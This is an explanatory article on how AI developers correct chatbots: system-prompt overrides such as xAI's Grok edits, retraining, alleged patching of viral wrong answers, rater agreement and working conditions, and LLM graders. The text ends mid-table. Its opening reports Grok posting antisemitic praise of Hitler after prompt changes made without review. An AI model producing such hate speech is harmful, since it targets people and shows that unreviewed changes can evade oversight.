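Besides pausing Grok's replies, xAI deleted posts, removed the outdated code and published the new system prompt. It also said it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". That sounds like an output filter, though xAI gave no details.

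Traces of the deleted posts remained online. Grok 4 had no surname, so when people asked for one, it searched the internet and found the viral MechaHitler meme. When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said. In mid-July xAI added lines to the prompt instructing Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity, to avoid searching in such cases, and to reach its own view without relying on Musk's (quoted in Willison, 2025).

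### Overrides and retraining compared

| Change | Speed | What it affects | Possible side effects | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual action in search | Can follow a new policy by a day; lifting it usually takes days or weeks | Some pages, a site or a whole host | Honest pages may lose visitors | The owner gets a message; searchers see nothing |
| Blocked AI Overview | Soon after a complaint, in the liver test case | Particular phrases | Few, but reworded questions get through | The summary is missing, without an explanation |
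| Edited system prompt | Immediate once live; the July fault lasted 16 hours | Every conversation that uses the prompt | Can change answers on other subjects | The text, if the company publishes it |
| Retraining | Weeks or months | Potentially every answer | Can weaken unrelated abilities | A new version, but rarely the data behind it |

Overrides are fast partly because they can skip the tests that a new model has to pass, but that speed also makes them risky. In May, one employee could change Grok's behavior across X without a review, and in July a code update changed it by accident. Testing doesn't always prevent problems, though, as the GPT-4o update showed.

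It is also hard to make an override affect every answer it should and no others. The block on the liver questions missed a reworded question. An instruction to match the tone of a post applied to millions of posts that nobody had tested it on. Retraining can teach a model to handle the reworded question too, but it can also weaken other skills, as it did with InstructGPT's French.

Some faults may be too deep for a prompt to fix. On July 12, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to correct Grok's politics through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). The foundation model is the text predictor produced by the first round of training, and Musk expected the next one to be much better. He seems to blame something different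 from what xAI's statement blamed, but the two explanations are compatible, because three lines of instructions could bring out antisemitic replies only if the model could already write them.

Outsiders can check overrides more easily than retraining, but only if companies let them. Willison (2026) describes Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts for its chat products, with an archive going back to July 2024. xAI also has a public collection of Grok's prompts, but the missing line in July showed that such collections can be incomplete. Even a complete collection would not show separate filters or sources that staff had blocked outside the prompt.

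## Do developers fix wrong answers one at a time?

Developers sometimes fix wrong answers one at a time, as when Google blocked its summaries for two questions about liver tests. Such fixes probably explain the corrected answers to some famous questions, but they don't explain chatbots' improvement in general. Some critics argue that chatbots have improved mainly because companies patch mistakes that become famous, and that the public mistakes these patches for progress. This is hard to confirm for any one question, because a corrected answer looks the same whether someone patched it or the model improved.

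### The patching argument

The October 2025 Mind Matters article *Verify, Then Trust* argues that language models do not improve themselves and that programmers keep putting "Band-Aids" on their faults. One of its examples is a riddle: John's mother had three children, named Snap, Crackle and what? Models used to answer "Pop", after the cartoon characters who advertise Rice Krispies. Newer models give the right answer, John. The article concludes that programmers "clearly" patched the error.

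Gary Smith, an emeritus professor of economics at Pomona College, asked an early version of ChatGPT how many bears the Russians had sent into space, and described the exchange in Mind Matters' *Internet Pollution* (2024). ChatGPT answered about 49 since 1957 and supplied names, including Belka and Strelka, who were two Soviet space dogs. On other occasions it answered 5 or 52. The correct number is zero. Smith predicted that "human handlers" would eventually train chatbots to give that answer, and the 2025 article reports that good models now do.

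François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, explained in more detail how such patching might work. In an August 2024 talk, transcribed by Metacast, he gave the example of asking whether ten kilos of steel weigh more than one kilo of feathers. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT answered that they weigh the same. The web is full of the trick question with one kilo of each, and the model repeated the usual answer regardless of the numbers.

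According to Chollet, developers fixed this question by treating it as a special case. They keep fine-tuning their models on new data from contractors, based partly on what users have asked before, so a question that fails tends to get fixed fairly soon. Chollet calls this a "constant game of whack-a-mole" in the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. He thinks each fix repairs only one question, which fails again once someone rephrases it or changes the names.

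In the talk, Chollet estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 people were working full time on training data for language models. In the textbook, he puts the number at "over 25,000" and describes their work more narrowly, as reviewing failures and suggesting better answers. He gives no source for either figure.

The narrower description probably overstates how many people patch mistakes. Raters also compare ordinary replies and write demonstrations, and some invent new problems. Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, a first-hand account, describes a job in which people must think of questions that the model cannot answer. If the model solves one quickly, they aren't paid for the time they spent on it. Writing such questions is quite different from correcting a blunder that has gone viral. Chollet's numbers therefore suggest that chatbots depend on a great deal of human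 work, but they don't measure how much of that work is patching.

Mind Matters also counts better arithmetic as a patch, because chatbots that used to get long multiplications wrong can now hand them to mathematical software. People built that software, but it corrects every multiplication, including ones nobody has complained about, so it is hardly an example of fixing answers one at a time.

### Why a corrected answer doesn't show what corrected it

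If a chatbot gets the Snap and Crackle riddle wrong one year and right the next, its developer may have added that riddle to the training data, but there are several other possible explanations.

The model may have learned from a broader set of examples. The riddle is a variation on an old playground joke. USC Digital Folklore Archives' *John's Mom Riddle* records a version in which John's mom has four kids, three of them called Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and gives the answer. A model trained on more riddles like this, or on more logic problems in general, could learn to look for the child already named in the question. It could then answer the version with Snap and Crackle even if nobody at the company had heard of it.

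Web search can also change an answer, though not always for the better. When Smith later put the bear question to Microsoft's Copilot, which cites web pages, it repeated the 49 bears and their names almost word for word. Three of its four sources were discussions of ChatGPT's mistake, so the publicity may have helped the error persist. A model that used the same pages correctly could have answered that there were no bears.

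Some answers become correct simply because newer information reaches the model. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Fable 5 model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. A couple of days later, Cook asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before the discovery, and Claude replied that no counterexample had been found (*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*). A later model can answer correctly from newer training text, or the same model can look it up. By the reasoning in the Mind Matters article, either would count as a Band-Aid.

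A wrong answer may also disappear because the company replaced the whole model. The Mind Matters article shows a 2024 picture in which ChatGPT drew four elephants when asked for none, and a 2025 picture with no elephants. The article presents the improvement as another patch, but OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's image generator in March 2025, so the two pictures may come from different models.

Finally, the change from a wrong answer to a right one may be luck. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer one minute and a wrong one the next. If an unchanged model is right half the time, someone who asks it twice, a year apart, has a 25% chance of seeing a wrong answer followed by a right one. People share the failures and not the successes, so a question that went viral after one unlucky answer will tend to look "fixed" when others try it.

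Results from a single question can be misleading. Confino (2023) reports on a Stanford study that compared the March and June versions of two OpenAI models. The researchers asked whether 17,077 is a prime number, which it is. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

James Zou, one of the researchers, suggested that tuning a model for some tasks can have unintended effects on others, though anyone who had tested only GPT-3.5 might have concluded that OpenAI had patched the question. It's also possible that neither model's ability to identify primes changed much, because a model that switches from usually answering "yes" to usually answering "no" will show the same large drop in accuracy on a question where the answer is yes.

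### A test for patching

A better test would compare dated versions of a model on three sets of questions:

- publicised questions that an earlier version got wrong
- close variants, with different names, objects or numbers
- unpublished questions of the same kind

A variant of the steel and feathers question might ask about eight kilos of iron and two kilos of wool. An unpublished question of the same kind could alter another well-known riddle so that the usual answer is wrong. The tester should choose unpublished questions that the old version gets wrong about as often as the publicised ones. Otherwise the publicised questions, which were picked because they had failed, may improve more by chance alone.

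With web search off, the tester asks two versions of the model each question many times, one version from before the publicity and one from after it. It is best to test both on the same day, so that the developer cannot train on the unpublished questions between rounds. Chollet said in the talk that questions are no longer fully private once testers send them to a company's model over the internet.

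Here are two invented sets of results, as percentages of correct answers:

| Questions | Old version | New version, narrow fix | New version, general learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicised | 20% | 98% | 96% |
| Close variants | 22% | 45% | 91% |
| Unpublished, same kind | 21% | 24% | 89% |

A simple measure of narrow fixing is the improvement on publicised questions minus the improvement on unpublished ones. If $P$ is the score on publicised questions and $U$ the score on unpublished ones, this is

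$$(P_{\text{new}} - P_{\text{old}}) - (U_{\text{new}} - U_{\text{old}})$$

In the narrow case, the difference is 78 − 3 = 75 points, so almost all of the improvement is confined to questions that people had complained about. In the general case, it is 76 − 68 = 8 points. A difference this small could come from a little patching on top of general learning, or from the choice of questions. The tester would need dozens of publicised questions to tell which.

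The other explanations would leave different patterns. If web search is responsible, answers to the publicised questions should improve only with search on. If the model was right half the time all along, both versions will answer correctly about 50% of the time when asked repeatedly. A better model should also improve on unrelated tasks, while a training set full of riddles should mainly help with riddles. Those two explanations are the hardest to separate because a new model often comes with new training data.

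A narrow improvement would still not prove that anyone made a deliberate fix. After a mistake goes viral, many web pages contain the question and the right answer, and the next model may memorize them. A line in the system prompt could have the same effect. To find out whether companies act on complaints, a tester could collect unpublished failures, report half privately to the developer and keep the rest secret. If the reported half improved much more in the next version, memorized web pages could not be the reason.

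### What variants and new puzzles have shown so far

Nobody seems to have published the full test, but there are partial versions. *You Can Probably Beat ChatGPT at These Math Brainteasers. Here's Why*, in Scientific American, describes a puzzle about missiles that ChatGPT had answered correctly. When the reporter changed the missiles to boats and altered the numbers, ChatGPT failed, as Chollet would predict. But this was one puzzle and an early chatbot, and the model could have learned the original from its training text without anyone patching the answer.

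Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, also checked whether models did well on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, only because they had learned its published questions. According to *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, a summary of a 2024 debate, many models had inflated scores but the leading ones did not, so narrow learning was a real problem but already a smaller one in the best models.

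Chollet designed ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, partly to rule out memorized answers. Each puzzle gives two or three examples of a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it. The puzzles all differ, so fixing the answer to one should not help much with the next. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Later that year, o3 scored around 76% in a cheaper setting and 87% in a more expensive one, according to a discussion under *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, a forum post about the August talk.

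Chollet partly changed his position, writing that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3" (quoted by Willison). o3's result is good evidence against the idea that models can only repeat answers to particular questions. It doesn't rule out the possibility that o3 was trained on the same kind of puzzle, since many ARC puzzles are public. In early, partial tests on a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, the cheaper version of o3 scored only 4%, so its new skill had clear limits.

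### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google, is the most recent large test of easy questions. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

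The researchers chose which kinds of task to cover by looking at mistakes that people had shared widely on X and Reddit, then wrote new questions of each kind. Each question had to be simple and relatable, and a wrong answer had to look absurd coming from a leading model. In May and June 2026, the researchers asked each of five models every question four times, and kept only the questions that produced at least one error. They grouped the final questions into families of four closely related ones.

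The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five could solve every family when given several chances, so they had the ability but didn't use it reliably.

At first sight, the drop from about 97% to about 86% seems to support Chollet's view that small changes break a patched answer. But a stricter score would be lower even for a model that nobody had ever patched. If a model has a 97% chance of being right each time, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting four answers in a row right is

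$$0.97^4 \approx 0.89$$

For 16 answers in a row, the chance is only about 61%. Real errors aren't independent, because a model that misreads a picture once will often misread it again. These figures therefore don't predict the exam results, but they show that a gap of this size can be explained without patches.

If developers patched wrong answers one at a time, models would do better on the famous version of a question than on its variants. The headline scores can't show whether this happens, because the exam's original questions were as new to the models as the variants were. The single-try scores count against the strongest form of the patching argument, because the best models got nearly all of the questions right, and developers could not have patched questions that nobody had published.

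That evidence has limits too. Developers had seen the same viral mistakes as the researchers, and may have trained their models on hundreds of similar questions. That would still be a response to bad publicity, though much broader than correcting a single answer. The selection rule was also fairly lenient. A model that is right 97% of the time has about a 46% chance of making at least one error in 20 tries, so some of the questions may have qualified because of a rare error.

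Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less there than it did with text. This looks more like a general weakness in reading images than a collection of unrelated questions that no one has fixed yet.

Kelly and colleagues released about a fifth of the exam's questions and kept the rest private, so future results could come close to a full test of whether developers fix wrong answers one at a time. If later models improve much more on the public questions than on the private ones, they have probably learned those specific questions, through patches or by accident. Equal improvement on both would mean they have learned something more general.

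Google is also looking for new failures. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is running a three-week public contest with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail. Critics are therefore right that developers collect their models' mistakes, but the contest doesn't show how Google will use them. It could patch individual answers, train a broader skill or only measure progress.

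### Problems with no known answer

Raters can't supply the correct answer to an unsolved mathematical problem because nobody knows it. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released a solution to one such problem, the invariant subspace problem, that an internal version of Claude had found. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space, in this case an infinite-dimensional one called a Hilbert space. The problem is whether every operator of a certain standard type must keep some smaller part of the space, other than a single point, within itself. Claude constructed one that doesn't, so the answer is no.

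Anthropic's researchers read the argument, confirmed it and improved its presentation. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent check in which three separate proof-checking programs accepted the formal version of the proof. The audit also notes that two papers posted online in 2023 had claimed the opposite answer, so a model that merely repeated the recent claims about this problem would have got it wrong.

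Claude could draw on work from the 1980s, when mathematicians found operators of this kind for a broader class of spaces, though not for Hilbert spaces. The new result shows that a language model can produce a correct answer that no one had put into its training data, which patching individual answers cannot explain, although it doesn't show that the model worked without human knowledge.

People contributed more visibly to some of the year's other results. In August, Anthropic (2026) announced progress on a question related to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros, leaving aside some trivial ones, lie where they should if the hypothesis is true. Claude raised the figure to 67.2%, drawing on decades of earlier research. A staff member had set the task, and the model succeeded only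 after what Anthropic calls "some encouraging prompts", which can keep a model working on a problem but don't supply the proof.

In November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, worked out with Claude and written in code that a computer can check. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". This suggests Alpöge contributed more in the earlier stages, which makes the proof a less clear example of what a model can do alone. But it is equally hard to explain by developers correcting individual answers, since no one could have given Claude the finished proof to learn.

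Some mathematicians are less impressed by Claude's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Andrew Blumberg, quoted in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*, pointed out that there are a great many polynomials to check, which is hard for people but not for machines. This is a reasonable doubt about how much insight the discovery took, but it doesn't support the claim that developers fix wrong answers one at a time, because a successful search still finds an answer that people did not have.

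None of these results shows how chatbots came to answer the bear question correctly. A company can train a model that solves research problems and also add a few examples about bears to its training data. The invariant subspace result also came from an internal model, not the version the public was using.

Human feedback may still have been important. The Reboot account, whose author also trains language models, credits problems written by paid workers with helping OpenAI and Google DeepMind reach gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. If that's right, the workers helped mainly by giving the models practice at reasoning, which the models could then use on problems the workers had never seen and could not have solved.

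## How reliable are the raters' judgments?

When two of InstructGPT's raters compared the same pair of replies, they chose the same one a bit less than three quarters of the time. That is clearly better than the 50% expected by chance, but a reward model still has to learn from many contradictory judgments. Some of the disagreement is error, but more of it seems to come from differences in taste or from vague prompts, where there may be no right answer.

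### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Two people who never read the replies would also agree on some of them, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' written rules, gives the formula:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. If both raters pick the first reply half the time, chance alone makes them both pick the first reply in 25% of cases and the second in another 25%, so $p_e$ is 0.5. If they actually agree 73% of the time, then

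$$\kappa = \frac{0.73 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.46$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these raters' agreement was a little under halfway between the two.

Raters can be right more often than they agree with each other. Suppose that one reply really is better and that each rater independently spots it with probability $p$. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. This equals 73% when $p$ is about 0.84, so under these assumptions, raters who agree 73% of the time could each be right about 84% of the time.

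Kappa can mislead when nearly all verdicts are the same. In a quality check for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how chatbots use remembered preferences, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs of test items and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, yet kappa was 0, because someone who accepted every pair without looking would match the second annotator just as often. It makes sense to report both kappa and the percentage of agreement.

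Researchers use a weighted kappa for graded scales, so that "better" against "slightly better" counts as a smaller disagreement than a reversed preference. Fleiss's kappa handles more than two raters. Neither statistic shows whether a rater would give the same answer again. To check that, *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) gave its annotators five of the questions twice.

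### Agreement among chatbot raters

OpenAI found that the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). A second group, which had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time (±1.3), so screening evidently wasn't necessary for that level of agreement.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a far higher figure, a weighted kappa of 0.89, for a public set of about 40,000 comparisons that the chipmaker NVIDIA collected from more than 6,400 people. But they calculated it after filtering the data. Three to five raters scored each pair of replies from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and the researchers kept the three scores closest to one another. If five raters gave −2, −1, 1, 1 and 2, the researchers would keep 1, 1 and 2 and discard the scores from the two people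 who preferred the first reply. They also dropped pairs on which even the closest three scores were far apart. They credit strict recruitment as well as filtering for the high agreement, but this kind of filtering would raise kappa even if the raters were no better than those in other studies.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined raters' individual judgments in two earlier data sets, MultiPref and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, and found much less agreement.

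| Comparisons | Kappa |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT's training raters | About 0.45, if chance agreement is 50% |
| MultiPref, before filtering | 0.27 (weighted) |
| HelpSteer2, before filtering | 0.39 (weighted) |
| HelpSteer3, after filtering | 0.89 (weighted) |

The weighted and unweighted figures aren't strictly comparable, and the tasks differ. Still, the figures give no sign that raters on the newer projects agreed more than InstructGPT's raters did, except where someone removed the disagreements.

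### Error, taste and values

If two raters disagree about whether a reply gives the correct dose of a medicine, at least one of them is wrong. On other questions, raters can disagree without either making a mistake. For example, one prompt that Zhang and colleagues looked at asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and people can reasonably prefer either the 356-word reply or the 53-word one.

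The researchers examined a sample of reply pairs where raters had disagreed about which reply was better, and recorded the likely causes, of which a disagreement could have several. The length of the reply contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. In about a fifth, the prompt was open to more than one reading. Factual mistakes and other errors in the replies contributed to only 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. These percentages are rough, because when the researchers classified the same disagreements independently, their agreement had a kappa of just under 0.6.

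Standard training makes little use of disagreement among raters. Developers commonly keep only the majority's choice. Zhang and colleagues found that the reward models they tested favored one reply about as strongly when raters had split as when they had agreed. A chatbot trained on such rewards will tend to favor the replies most raters prefer, as though everyone preferred them.

Disagreement between people could reflect real preferences on both sides, but that is harder to say when raters contradict themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for raters who had scored the same or very similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. One rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10 points, then 50, then 100. Another rated a request for help disabling a reactor's safety systems 100 for harmfulness and a reworded version 0.

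Those are extreme cases. About 20% of the closely matched pairs in one data set, and about 36% in the other, had scores at least 15 points apart. The researchers also found 44 pairs with identical prompts and identical replies. They judged that 25 of these involved content, such as a greeting, that gave the rater no real basis for an opinion. In another 14, the rater seemed to have weighed legitimate considerations differently each time, for instance by treating a neutral answer as balanced one time and evasive another.

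Repeating an item, rewording it or swapping the order of the replies helps to separate error from values. If a rater's verdict changes, it is weak evidence of what that person values. If two raters are each consistent but still disagree, they may have different values, or they may have read the guidelines differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and the other may take it to mean comforting. Repeating the question won't show which explanation is right, so someone has to ask the raters how they understood the guidelines.

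Removing the least consistent raters from the second data set changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. It isn't clear that the new verdicts were better. The more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, but a rater who gave every alarming prompt a score of 100 would also be perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that this kind of filtering produces a better reward model.

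### The weaknesses Google has recorded

High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because raters can make the same mistake. The Google documents that Oard quoted mention shared blind spots around technical queries, popularity and fresh results. The 2021 document says raters can misjudge fresh results because they don't always pay enough attention to freshness or because they lack the "time context" of the query.

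The second reason is that raters lack some of the information they need to judge results. Suppose someone searches for a football score during the match, and a rater grades the results days later, when an article from that evening and one from the next morning look equally good. Ten raters in the same position would probably agree with one another and all overlook the timing of the search. Google could show them when the search took place, but even careful raters can't tell how many people want a given page, for which Google has click data.

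The quoted passages show that Google knew of these problems, but none gives an error rate, so we can't tell from them how much the problems affect the IS score.

### Who does the work

The fullest reporting on raters' working conditions concerns GlobalLogic, the Hitachi subsidiary that supplies raters for Gemini and AI Overviews. According to the Guardian investigation that Casilli reproduces, the company began with 25 "super raters" in 2023 and expanded the group to almost 2,000. Most of the early recruits had been teachers. Others were writers or had master's degrees in fine arts, and a few had doctorates in subjects such as physics.

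Workers told the Guardian that pay started at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for super raters. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) relays WIRED's figures of $28 to $32 for super raters GlobalLogic employed directly and $18 to $22 for subcontracted workers doing the same job. Neither range starts at $21, so the two accounts don't quite match.

One rater said her time limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15, with about 500 words to read, check and rate in each reply. If a task has two replies, reading both takes roughly four minutes, so the new limit would have cut the time left for checking facts from about 26 minutes to 11. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, the writer who had to enter details about chemotherapy, received less than a week of training. She recalled that managers first told her to put quality before quantity, but two months later told her to "just get the numbers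 done".

Raters also had to work outside their expertise. Google told its contractors in December 2024 that they could no longer skip prompts for lack of specialist knowledge, even on health. They had to rate the parts they understood and add a note. OpenAI had generally instructed InstructGPT's raters to skip such tasks. One super rater told the Guardian that he recently had to check answers on astrophysics and mathematics, though he had no knowledge of either.

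When two GlobalLogic raters disagreed, they met to reach a consensus. One worker said the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing their answer. If that happened often, the final ratings would show more agreement than the raters' independent opinions did, and kappa calculated from them would be a poor measure of reliability.

WIRED reported that GlobalLogic dismissed more than 200 raters in August 2025. One of them, Andrew Lauzon, said the only reason he received was a "ramp-down on the project". Some workers suspected retaliation for their complaints about pay and conditions, and others feared that they had trained an AI system to replace them. Google replied that it audits its suppliers, and that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors employed the raters and were responsible for their working conditions. GlobalLogic declined to comment to the Guardian.

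Reports from other companies are patchier. In *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026), the reporter behind the Guardian investigation describes Meta employees whom the company had moved to an AI team. They said the work involved labeling data for Meta's model, and one asked in an internal chat whether they could swap places with someone who was losing their job. Meta did not respond to a request for comment. The account shows that a technology company's own staff now do some of this work, but it gives no evidence of how good their labels are.

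### The labor complaints

In February 2025, the Alphabet Workers Union filed a complaint against GlobalLogic with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that protects workers' right to organize. The union accused the company of banning talk about pay from its online social channels and of firing Ricardo Levario, a team leader who had raised the subject (Eidelson, 2025, *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*). The NLRB can order a company to reinstate a worker with back pay but can't impose punitive damages.

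There is no known ruling. The docket for this complaint, NLRB's *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025), still listed it as open in December 2025. A second complaint, from March 2025, added an allegation of surveillance and was still open in February 2026, according to NLRB records. A third, from May 2025, concerns a dismissal and was still open in April 2026. Part of the delay may have come from the board, which had too few members to function in spring 2025, according to Fraizer's *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (2025).

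Two other cases went further. NLRB's *Raterlabs, Inc* (2024) records a July 2025 settlement over workplace rules at another supplier of raters, in a case that also named Google and Appen. In April 2026 the board ruled that Google was a joint employer of writers and design analysts at Accenture Flex and had to bargain with their union. Google planned to appeal (Smith, 2026, *Google Will Appeal NLRB’s Joint Employer Ruling*), and the decision lets it contest the issue in court (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling*). The ruling doesn't cover GlobalLogic's raters, but if it survives, Google will find it harder to argue that it isn't responsible for contractors' working conditions.

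### Does pressure make ratings worse?

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers at 28 suppliers. Of those with a target time per task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. According to the report's summary, 87% were "regularly" assigned tasks they had not trained for, but this includes people who said it happened about once a month. 46% said it happened several times a week or more.

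The union recruited respondents through social media and workers' networks, so people with grievances were probably more likely to take part. Even a representative survey would measure what raters think of their work, not how accurate it is. Lauzon said, more specifically, that managers told raters to ask Gemini about things they didn't know instead of researching them. A rater who does that may approve Gemini's mistakes by relying on its answers.

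No one has published a measurement of how GlobalLogic's ratings changed when the time limits did. The company could get one without much difficulty by randomly assigning the same tasks to raters with 15 or 30 minutes, planting factual errors in some replies and counting how many each group caught. The group with less time would very plausibly catch fewer, but the size of the difference matters. A drop of two percentage points in the share of errors caught might be acceptable in exchange for twice as many ratings, but a drop of 20 would not be.

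### Remedies and their costs

Test questions with known answers catch careless raters. If one task in 20 is a test, testing takes up 5% of paid time, and someone has to write the questions and make sure the answer key is right. Such tests work for questions of fact but not for questions of taste. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic expected its content moderators to be 97% accurate. On a comparison where raters naturally agree about 73% of the time, they could meet such a target only by learning to guess the answer key. Mistakes in the key also hurt workers, since suppliers suspend people who miss their targets. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 88% of those who had been through a suspension said they received no pay for it.

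Repeating questions is a cheaper way to check raters because nobody needs to know the correct answers. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that checking everything is expensive, but argue that even a small set of repeated items can be informative. They leave open how much checking is needed to improve the data meaningfully.

Using several raters reduces random errors. If each is right 84% of the time and they err independently, a majority of three is right about 93% of the time and a majority of five about 97%. At $21 an hour and 15 minutes per task, 10,000 comparisons cost $52,500 in wages with one rater each, $157,500 with three and $262,500 with five. To save money, OpenAI had only one person label most of InstructGPT's comparisons. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), at least three experts judged each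 pair of AI-written research reports, and the majority view was used. The 16 experts were also rotated across questions to reduce individual bias. Adding raters doesn't correct errors that all of them share, and where they disagree about taste, it only shows which taste is more common.

Experts can catch mistakes that others miss, so using them is the obvious remedy for the technical queries in Google's document. GlobalLogic's starting wage for super raters was about 30% higher than for generalists. The extra pay is largely wasted if a physicist has to rate answers about bladder cancer, so the company also has to match tasks to raters' expertise and let raters decline tasks. Expertise won't necessarily lead to higher agreement. Wang and colleagues required raters of science questions to have a relevant degree, and the weighted kappa was 0.894, compared with 0.896 for general questions.

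Clearer guidelines cost little per rating. A rule to prefer the shorter of two complete answers would settle many disputes over length, but it would impose the company's taste on the raters and, through them, on users. Raters also need time to train on each revision, which can leave older ratings inconsistent with the new rules.

Developers can also keep raters' disagreements in the training data. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on every rater's verdict and had them predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. These models scored 0.16 higher at telling divisive pairs from ones that raters agreed on, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A developer could use such a model to have the chatbot ask what the user wants when opinions are likely to differ. However, the method needs several verdicts per pair, so it costs about as much as a majority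 vote.

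## Are models replacing the raters?

Language models now do much of the grading of search results at companies including Microsoft, Pinterest and Dropbox. The models are far cheaper and faster than human raters. All three companies still have people grade a smaller set of results to check whether the models' grades are any good.

Chatbot developers have made a similar change. A model, in place of a rater, can compare two replies, and in mathematics and code a program can often check whether an answer is correct. The main risk of using a model is that it may make the same mistakes as the system it grades.

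### How Dropbox Dash gets its grades

Dropbox Dash searches a company's documents, messages and other records, then passes the best results to a language model that writes an answer. The ranking model that picks those results learns from graded examples. In *Using LLMs to amplify human labeling and improve Dash search relevance*, Meyerzon (2026) explains how Dropbox produces these examples.

First, a small group of people grades results from 1 (not worth showing) to 5 (a close match to what the user wants). They see only non-sensitive internal data, never customers' documents. A language model then grades the same results by following written instructions in its prompt. Dropbox compares the model's grades $m_i$ with the human grades $h_i$ using the mean squared error:

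$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - h_i)^2$$

The error is 0 if the model's ratings always match people's, and 16 if they are always at opposite ends of the scale. Squaring makes large mistakes count for much more than small ones. Suppose people rated four results 5, 4, 2 and 1, and the model rated them 5, 3, 2 and 4. The error is (0 + 1 + 0 + 9) / 4 = 2.5, and nearly all of it comes from the last result.

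Staff then improve the prompt, much as Google's staff revise the manual for raters. They concentrate on cases where the model's grades conflict with users' behavior, such as a document that people open despite its low grade. Some mistakes happen because the model lacks background, as when it takes "diet sprite" for a soft drink rather than a performance management tool used inside Dropbox. Dropbox therefore lets the model look up unfamiliar terms before grading. The company also uses DSPy, a software library that automatically adjusts the prompt to bring the model's grades closer to people's.

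Once the language model's error is low enough, it grades hundreds of thousands or even millions of results, and these grades train the ranking model. Dropbox estimates that this multiplies human effort by 100, so a million grades would be based on about 10,000 from people. The language model is too slow to rank results while a user waits, so Dropbox uses it only to train the smaller ranking model.

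### Bing's comparison with human graders

Microsoft did this earlier and on a larger scale. Its search engine, Bing, has used language models alongside expert human graders for most of its offline quality measures since late 2022. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) was the first large public demonstration that language models' grades could be better than raters'.

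The researchers could make that claim because they tested graders against feedback from people who had made the searches themselves and knew what they had wanted, instead of treating raters' grades as the truth. The feedback came from about fifty countries and gave them about 2.5 million pairs of results in which the searcher preferred one to the other. They then measured how well each kind of grader predicted those preferences.

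| Grader | Accuracy relative to typical crowd workers | Relative cost | Time to get grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 8 | Hours to days |
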